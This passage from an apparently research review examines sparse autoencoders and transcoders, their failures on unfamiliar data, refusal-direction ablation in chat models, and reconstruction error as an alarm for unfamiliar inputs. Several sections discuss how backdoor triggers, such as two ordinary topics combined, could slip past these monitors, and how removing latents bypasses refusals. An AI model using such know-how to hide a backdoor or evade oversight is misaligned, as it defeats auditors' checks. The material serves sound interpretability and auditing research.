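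They then simplified the second attention layer, which does the finding. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier tokens to read from. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most, and another replaced each vector with the nearest of a set of typical ones. They fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. A third, which didn't depend on data, made the layer read only from the token with the highest score.

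The simplified model, with just four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

The third simplification erred in the other direction. It matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better on nesting deeper than in training, where the original got about 75% right. This kind of error is more worrying in an audit, because auditors who relied on the copy would miss some of the original's failures.

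The gap also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one part of the attention in one model, agreement on those words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

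Fitting the simplifications to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a method that keeps only the largest variation in the model's activations will drop features that account for little of it, even if those features are present in the data and important on new inputs. They studied small models and simplified only one component at a time.

### Good scores with the wrong directions

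Researchers often take good reconstruction of activations as evidence that a dictionary's latents correspond to the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

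When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because when all directions were equally common, those three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

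An explained variance of 71% is too low to show that a dictionary can reconstruct almost perfectly with the wrong latents. But on another synthetic benchmark, two of the failing types explained 89% of the variance, even though the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was only about 0.5.

In a real model, the true directions are unknown. There, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. For one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

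| What stays random | Explained variance | Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions, kept near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions, fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights, fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of how interpretable the latents are, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version kept near its random start scored 0.88. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

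Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match the trained ones is a little strong. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. Directions kept near a random start also aren't fully random, because each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a true direction unrelated to that start. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, lowered the detection score only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The usual tests do seem too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues didn't try transcoders, and they present the result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

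### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which the correct decomposition of each MLP's output is known. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. Its output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the form a dictionary assumes.

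They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The transcoder's normalised error was 1.0%, and the SAE's was 3.8%. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

The SAE had the easier task because its input is the vector it has to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues think this is why it did worse, since an SAE can learn convenient directions that add up to the right output, while a transcoder also has to compute from the layer's input which neurons are active.

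The transcoder had the advantage of having the same structure as the layer it copied. But it also scored higher in every variant where the sparsity rule differed from the layer's, for example 0.66 against 0.38 when only four latents could be active. This is good evidence that copying a computation identifies its parts better than copying its result does, at least in a small model with sparse neurons. Low error doesn't guarantee a close match, though. The transcoder's error on ordinary stories was only 1%, but its match to the true vectors was still far from exact.

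### Latents that are single neurons

In ordinary models, a transcoder's latents can also be compared with the layer's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents were close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions nearly the same as those of the neuron's own weights. These neuron-like latents are a minority of each dictionary, but in later layers they usually account for more than half of all latent activations.

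Neuron-like latents also seem to recur most reliably across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million latents, about 22,000 had a match, and slightly under half of those were neuron-like. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of latents with a match.

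The Jacobians show a similar split. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone also gave about 0.3, while all the others together gave about 0.05. This suggests that most of the dictionary captures little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input, even on familiar text. Olah's point about side effects is a reason for caution, since a good explanation shouldn't match the layer's Jacobian perfectly.

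The remaining latents can still detect something real in the text without corresponding to a step that the model performs. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that respond to common two-word phrases and found one for about 76% of the phrases, while single neurons matched almost none. By contrast, some neuron-like latents clearly do correspond to a step that the model performs. Removing the contribution of a group of them from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

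Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. One would expect this if many of those long-range connections are shortcuts, but Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary too.

For finding hidden behaviour, neurons have the advantage that they are part of the model even if no text activates them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that initialising a transcoder's encoder with the neurons' directions raised the share of latents resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%. In principle, this could give a transcoder a latent for a neuron that clean data never activates. But their method initialises the decoder at zero, and a latent that stays inactive throughout training gets no gradient, so its decoder weights would stay at zero and it could not affect the output. Copying the neurons' output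 weights into the decoder as well would avoid this.

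## What do experiments on real models show when the training data is restricted?

In real language models, two SAEs trained on different text can get similar scores but differ greatly in how well they describe a particular behaviour. The clearest example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, which an SAE trained on web text captures only in scattered pieces. None of these experiments tested transcoders.

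### Web text against chats

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on The Pile, which they treat as general web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chat models. The two SAEs had identical settings, including 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each.

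They also wrapped every web document in the model's chat format, as if a user had sent it. Both SAEs therefore saw the special tokens that mark the end of a message, which matters because the model's decision to refuse is measured at those tokens. The usual scores came out like this:

| Trained on | Tested on | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
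| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.16% | 96.18% |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.42% | 95.07% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.81% | 97.11% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.15% | 93.66% |

Each SAE did best on the kind of text it was trained on. On chats, the two SAEs differ by only about one percentage point in loss recovered. The gap in explained variance is larger: the web-text SAE leaves 24.58% of the variance unexplained and the chat SAE leaves 18.84%, so the web-text SAE's error is about 30% larger. But we can't tell from either score which concepts account for the extra error.

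### Testing the two SAEs on refusal

Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Removing this refusal direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. To find the direction in Qwen, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average.

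This gave them a direction they knew to be important before looking at any latents, which studies of dictionaries usually lack. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activation differed between the harmful and the harmless instructions. They then found the weighted sum of the top $k$ latents' decoder directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

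The chat SAE's latents were also easier to understand. Its top two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and its third was active at the end of harmless requests. The web-text SAE's top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

Kissane and colleagues then chose the latent in each SAE whose direction was closest to the refusal direction, and removed its direction from every layer while the model answered 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals better than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text latent seemed to represent harm in general, because it was active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred.

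Their explanation is that web text often mentions harm but seldom contains someone asking for help with it, so a latent for harmful requests would reduce the error only slightly. This agrees with the frequency calculation for rare concepts. It also means the experiment tests a behaviour that is rare in the training text rather than absent from it. A backdoor that never operates on that text would have no such scattered latents unless other concepts supplied them.

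This interim report has substantial limits. Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained one ReLU SAE on each dataset. Without repeated runs, it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance, although the results are all in the same direction. Kissane and colleagues also didn't try wider SAEs on web text, which might have learned a refusal latent.

### Did the data matter more than the model?

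A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and then gets further training (finetuning) on conversations. Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one on each of the same two datasets, and tested how well they reconstructed the refusal direction from the chat version. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, so matching the type of text helped more than matching the model.

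This result is slightly odd, because an SAE can hardly learn a refusal mechanism from a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Probably the base model already represents something like "this is a harmful request", and finetuning linked that representation to refusal.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a dictionary can work well beyond its training data. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on only web text and base models, at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Then they changed the data and the model separately. Moving from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on chats and chat models.

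The percentages seem to be percentage points, since Galichin and colleagues add them together. If so, the loss is noticeable, because an SAE that left 20% of the variance unexplained on web text would leave nearly 28% unexplained on a chat model's conversations. Only the Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in the base models' training data.

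An SAE might transfer only because finetuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13–17% of them. On these tokens, the SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured much of what finetuning had changed. It did so with different latents, since only 10–50% of the latents active for either model were active for both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that finetuning changes when existing features are active instead of adding new ones.

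They tested this on refusal too, in Gemma 2 2B. The best latent from the web-text SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and a combination of 64 latents reached 0.51. Yet removing that combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the refusal direction itself did. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

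The two studies mostly agree about the facts. An SAE trained on web text contains much of what refusal needs, but it is spread across separate latents, and a researcher has to know which prompts produce refusals to find them. Galichin and colleagues also chose 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activations on the same prompts. Only 5 of these were among the first 64, and removing the combination of the new latents still left about 70% of the answers safe. Even with the right dictionary and prompts, the researchers couldn't find the refusal mechanism in a model where it wasn't operating.

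This could partly help with detecting backdoors. If the attacker's training reuses existing features, a dictionary fitted to clean data may already have latents for the planted response, such as insulting the user. Those latents would activate when the trigger was present, and someone inspecting them might notice. But they wouldn't reveal the backdoor before then, and they don't describe the rule that connects the trigger to the response.

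### One concept in several kinds of question

Restricted data can also cause problems after a dictionary is trained, when a researcher uses a few examples to find the latent for a concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this using the concept of answerability, meaning whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used only the published Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, with about 131,000 latents.

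They took 2,000 questions about short passages from a standard dataset called SQuAD, half of them answerable, and looked for single latents that separated the two halves. They then tried the best latents on questions of other kinds:

- similar questions about passages from another dataset
- yes/no questions about a passage
- equations in which a variable might have no given value
- the ages of people who were either well-known actors or invented names

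As a comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector, on the same SQuAD questions.

The best latents were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, and the probe about 90%. Results on other questions were erratic. Several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on the other passage questions, but the latents did badly on yes/no questions. A few latents did well on the questions about actors, while the probe did badly. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

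When Heindrich and colleagues searched with examples from each dataset in turn, they found a latent for each that was more than 80% accurate. The SAE therefore had useful latents for all five kinds of question, but searching with SQuAD alone often led to the wrong ones. A search for a general "deception" or "backdoor" latent using a few familiar examples could fail in the same way. Rewording the prompts made little difference, so the latents weren't merely matching a phrase.

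The linear probe's failures suggest that the problem isn't only in the SAEs. The model may have no single representation of answerability, in which case a dictionary that split answerability by subject would describe the model correctly.

Good results on unseen data can mean several things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a combination of latents may correctly ignore unfamiliar images yet detect its own concept poorly, or may detect a new concept accurately but cover only part of it. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, the best combinations of latents had F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms, of 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. A linear classifier on the original activations scored 0.998. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labels, so this comparison shows only that the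 information was easy to reach in the activations and harder to reach through these latents.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A dictionary can fail when two concepts occur together for the first time, even if every concept is common in the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts that share a space of only two dimensions. The training data contains the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data contains the first with the third. The paper's SAE failed to reconstruct this new combination.

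A version small enough to work out by hand shows how it can happen. Let the three concepts have strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, none of them negative, and let their directions be

$$w_1 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad w_2 = (0, 1), \qquad w_3 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

These are 120° apart. The activation is $y = z_1w_1 + z_2w_2 + z_3w_3$. Suppose one ReLU latent has to equal $z_1$ on both training combinations. Its encoder must give 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$, and in two dimensions only one set of weights does that:

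$$\text{ReLU}\left(-\tfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\,y_1\right)$$

where $y_1$ is the first entry of $y$. This is exactly right throughout the training data. When the first and third concepts occur together, it equals $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_3)$. By symmetry, the latent for the third concept equals $\text{ReLU}(z_3 - z_1)$. If both concepts are present at full strength, both latents are 0.

The activation still contains the information, however. It is then $(0, -1)$, which equals $w_1 + w_3$, and no other combination of at most two of the directions gives it without a negative strength. Someone who knew the three directions could recover the strengths by searching for the best sparse combination on each input. This search, called sparse coding, takes much longer than a single pass through an encoder.

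Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger tests on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, again leaving some combinations out of the training data. A simple classifier used the recovered strengths to decide whether the first concept was stronger than 0.5. When the strengths came from a search on each input using the true directions, the classifier was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations at every size. When a classical method learned the directions from the data, accuracy reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a classifier on the raw activations. With thousands of concepts, the classical method also failed to learn the directions well. The SAEs gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

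In a test with 100 concepts, the classical method recovered them almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, while the SAEs did worse however many examples they had. The main problem was that the SAEs had learned decoder directions that were substantially wrong, although the hand-made example might suggest that the encoder was at fault. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with a search on each input, recovery hardly improved.

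These results all come from synthetic data, but the same paper also compares the methods on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The methods rank in the same order there, with small differences between them. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma, the classical method averaged 95.8%, the SAE 94.6% and the raw activations 95.6%. But those tests used familiar kinds of text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural language. Such a benchmark would be useful because an attacker could easily choose a trigger combining two ordinary topics that never occur together.

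### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

Some of the more encouraging results come from vision models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs that three image models produced for about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They trained linear classifiers on the SAEs' latents, also using ImageNet photographs, and tested them on four other image sets that use the same classes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a classifier trained on the model's original output.

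| Image model | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Deliberately hard photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues found that SAE latents improved DINOv2's accuracy on three of four image sets, considerably so on hard photographs, but the loss on the fourth, art, was larger than any of the gains. ResNet lost accuracy on all four. They still conclude that SAE latents improve generalisation. They suspect that ResNet did worse because it had learned only from ImageNet, so its representations were less general. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers without SAEs.

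The SAEs were trained only on photographs, but the latents from DINOv2 kept working on pencil sketches. A dictionary can evidently extend to a new style if the underlying model represents a sketched dog much as it represents a photographed one. The test sets contain no new kinds of object, so the experiment can't show what happens to a concept that was missing from the SAE's training data.

### How much data does an SAE need?

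A researcher worried about missing concepts might train the SAE on more text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of doing so. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text, and compared each with the same type of SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

Using more text did little to improve loss recovered, the usual measure. The result with 5 million tokens was close to the result with the full 500 million, and the results with 25 or 50 million were generally very close. Most other scores, such as how well a language model could describe a latent, went up and down with no steady trend.

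The latents themselves told a different story. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller-data SAE with one in the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. In Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
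|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so different tokens can use different numbers.)

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one example, a latent for medical topics in the 5-million-token SAE was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Closely aligned latents did agree in meaning, such as a pair for comparative adjectives followed by "than". Two of the three published example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

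These figures show that loss recovered can stop improving long before the latents stop changing, so two researchers could each train on 50 million tokens, get the same score and report different concepts. They don't show that 71% of the latents in the 50-million-token SAE were wrong, because the larger SAE isn't ground truth either.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, training on a random tenth of the text produces the same dictionary as training on all of it, provided that there is only one best dictionary for the text and training finds it. If the text is clean, nothing in either sample would lead training to include a feature for a backdoor.

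### Training on the subject of interest

One remedy for a missing concept is to train the SAE on text that contains it. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on only the users' half of chat conversations, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens of web text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text explained more of the variance and recovered more of the loss on that text than SAEs trained on broad data, because they could use all their latents on one subject.

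A milder version keeps the general text and adds more text on a rare topic. According to Kissane and colleagues, Bricken and others at Anthropic added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's usual training data. The SAE then learned more latents about the subject, and classifiers built on those latents improved. Heindrich and colleagues say that such classifiers were competitive with linear probes but more brittle, and that a difference in formatting alone between the training datasets could make them worse.

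*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed et al., 2024) describes specialised SAEs for rare concepts, which can be trained even if nobody has already collected text on the subject. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method retrieves passages related to a chosen subject from a large collection and trains on those, so that rare features of the subject have enough examples.

All of these methods require someone to name the subject. An auditor could oversample text about weapons, fraud and computer intrusion on general suspicion, and might then include a trigger related to one of them. This wouldn't help with a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because it has no subject.

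### Selecting for variety

Researchers can also select training data for variety rather than by subject. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. With 1–10% of the activations retained, random selection kept reconstruction closer to that of the full-data SAE. Farthest-point sampling gave latents that a language model could describe better in 79% of the comparisons. It also favoured long activation vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B the average length rose by 29% at the smallest sample size.

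Farthest-point sampling could help capture a mechanism that nobody has thought of, provided that it is active somewhere in the original text. If a trigger occurs only once, randomly keeping 1% of the activations has a 99% chance of losing that example. Farthest-point sampling would probably keep it if the trigger produced an unusual activation, but one example is too few to train a latent. Ghosh and colleagues didn't plant a rare concept to test whether it survived the selection, though this would be a simple experiment.

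### Letting the model write the training text

A backdoored model was trained on its trigger, so the text it generates could in principle contain the trigger, even if the auditor has never seen it. *FaithfulSAE* tests SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself, though the purpose is to avoid text that the model never learned to handle. Each model generated the text for its SAEs from only the token that marks the beginning of a text, producing roughly 100 million tokens in most cases.

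Training SAEs on the model's own text instead of web text gave mixed results. The paper counts a latent as fake if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake latents in five of seven models. The exceptions were the Pythia models, whose own training data closely resembled the web text. In tests of how well a classifier could use the latents, the SAEs trained on the model's own text did better in 12 of 18 cases.

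Agreement between training runs didn't improve in the same way. For Pythia 2.8B, two runs on self-generated text shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13–22% for runs on instruction-following text. But runs on web text usually shared slightly more latents than runs on self-generated text. For Llama 3.2 3B, runs shared 22% on each of the two web datasets and 18% on the model's own text. The researchers suspect that the generated text wasn't varied enough, and they suggest sampling more randomly. In Gemma 2B's sample, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token.

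Sampling text from the model is the only one of these changes to the data that could supply a trigger without anyone knowing its subject or finding it in existing text. It works only if the model has learned to write the trigger as well as react to it. If the attacker hid the trigger in ordinary documents and trained the model to predict every token, the model may sometimes produce it. If the attacker trained the model only on the replies to prompts, as is common for chat models, training did not directly teach it to write the trigger. Even if the model writes the trigger once per billion tokens on average, a sample of 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

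## Does reconstruction error give warning when an input is unfamiliar?

Reconstruction error usually rises on unfamiliar inputs, but it also rises when the novelty is harmless, and some new behaviour barely raises it. Detectors built on SAEs have worked very well on text full of typos but much less well on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

### Turning an error into an alarm

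A direction that an SAE lacks stays in the residual, as $v$ did in the backdoored layer. A large residual may therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Researchers can measure the residual while the model runs, without knowing anything about the input.

The number of active latents may also rise, because an SAE without the right direction may use several wrong ones to approximate it. (This signal isn't available with TopK, which fixes the number.)

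To use either measure as an alarm, a researcher picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. A threshold of 2.5 flags both unfamiliar inputs, a detection rate of 100%, but also one of the three familiar inputs, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

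AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Here the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Clean data are enough to set a threshold for reconstruction error. If 99% of clean inputs score below it, the false-alarm rate on similar inputs will be about 1%. Measuring the detection rate requires testing the alarm on unfamiliar inputs, and the alarm can't flag an input before it occurs. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, even a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

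The missing part also has to stand out from the SAE's ordinary errors. Suppose the squared error on clean activations averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 70. A missing direction of strength 2.5 typically adds about 6, which would usually go unnoticed. The direction would need a strength of about 4.5 to push an average input over the threshold.

Reconstruction error is also harder to use as a warning on long prompts. One token with 100 times the usual error raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only about 10%. Using the largest error in the prompt avoids this dilution, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If tokens were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of 1,000-token prompts.

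### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026, presented at ICML), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, which are simple stories written by GPT-4. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories. The stories should contain no typos, so typos were new to both the model and the SAEs. When they put a typo in every word, the number of different latents that activated in layer 6 rose by nearly 30%.

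They combine this signal with the reconstruction error in an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training tokens on which that latent was active. The second term gives rare latents more weight. A latent active on 1% of tokens gets a weight of 4.6, one active on a millionth of tokens gets 13.8, and one active on half of them gets 0.

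With typos in 80% of the words, thresholds based on the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores gave these results:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% |

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.999 at this level of typos and 0.815 when 20% of the words had one. Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how far an activation lies from the familiar ones, scored 0.982 and 0.762 without an SAE, so the SAE helped, but not by much. The combined score's results don't show how well reconstruction error would do alone.

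Suresh and colleagues also retrained the SAE from three other random starting points and got nearly identical distributions of the score, even though such runs learn different latents.

But the score doesn't show whether an unfamiliar input is dangerous or harmless. Its mean was 527.9 on clean stories, 558.0 on modern poetry, 568.7 on stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 on Shakespeare. A threshold set to catch heavily misspelt text would therefore also flag most of Shakespeare.

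A larger test used a published SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Choosing latents by their correlation with success guaranteed some difference, but the total number of active latents was also higher for successful prompts.

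A detector that used only the count of extra latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly. It caught 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and raised a false alarm on 32% of the other prompts. That is too inaccurate for an alarm, although the task was hard because the "familiar" prompts were also attempted jailbreaks. The experiment didn't test how well the count separates jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

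*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a design closer to that task, training SAEs only on activations from safe prompts, about 206,000 for each of six language models. The paper notes that the same sparsity penalty has less effect in a model with larger activations. Counts of active latents therefore aren't comparable between models, and each model needs its own threshold.

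High reconstruction error may also mean that an input is new to the SAE but not to the model. In the TinyStories experiment, the SAE and the model were trained on the same text, but usually they aren't. Kissane and colleagues' SAE, which was trained on web text, did worse on conversations even though the model was a chat model. In such cases the error is still a useful warning to someone relying on the SAE, but it isn't evidence that the model is doing anything unusual.

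### Unfamiliar images

Two papers from 2026 describe ways to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers using an SAE's latents instead of its reconstruction error. Both use TopK SAEs trained on ImageNet photographs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the average latent activations for each ImageNet class at several layers. They then measure the cosine similarity between a new image's latents and the average for its predicted class.

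*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses only the classifier's summary vector for the whole image. It takes the latents that are usually strongest for the predicted class and compares how the total activation is divided among them.

The table shows results for the same vision transformer. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the alarm fails to flag when its false-alarm rate is 5%.

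| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, Karmacharya et al. | Missed | AUROC, Oh et al. | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 0.726 | 83.8% | 0.722 | 82.4% |
| NINCO (classes close to ImageNet's) | 0.873 | 47.8% | 0.857 | 48.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.929 | 26.9% | 0.921 | 26.0% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 20.2% | 0.911 | 30.4% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.964 | 15.2% | 0.952 | 17.8% |

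Both SAE-based methods work well when the new images are very different from the familiar ones. Karmacharya and colleagues' method missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits. But both methods miss more than 80% of the images in SSB-Hard, which are more similar to the familiar ones. Methods without an SAE also do poorly on SSB-Hard, and the best of them perform nearly as well as the SAE methods overall.

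The most useful layer also varies. Early layers were better for textures and corrupted photographs, and the final layer was better for NINCO. Monitoring only one layer could therefore miss an unfamiliar input that would be obvious at another.

### New behaviour made of familiar parts

Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the misses. The iNaturalist photographs that the classifier mistook for plant pots activated many of the latents typical of plant pots, though more weakly than images of real plant pots did, and hardly activated those typical of rosehips. So the SAE represented these unfamiliar images largely with latents typical of a familiar class.

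Reconstruction error can also miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. If each concept has its own direction and the SAE has learned them all, it can reconstruct without error a combination that never occurred in training. The energy score may not rise much either, because the latents involved may all be common ones, and the score adds them up one at a time without accounting for which ones occur together. A backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless questions when two ordinary topics appear together could produce such activations.

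Scoring unusual pairs of latents might help, but the SAE for Llama has 65,536 latents. These form about two billion pairs, so harmless text would constantly produce new pairs.

Failures caused by overlapping concepts are easier to detect from reconstruction error. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, the latents for both concepts in the new combination were 0, so the whole activation was left in the residual unless another latent was active.

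### Using the error to decide when to steer

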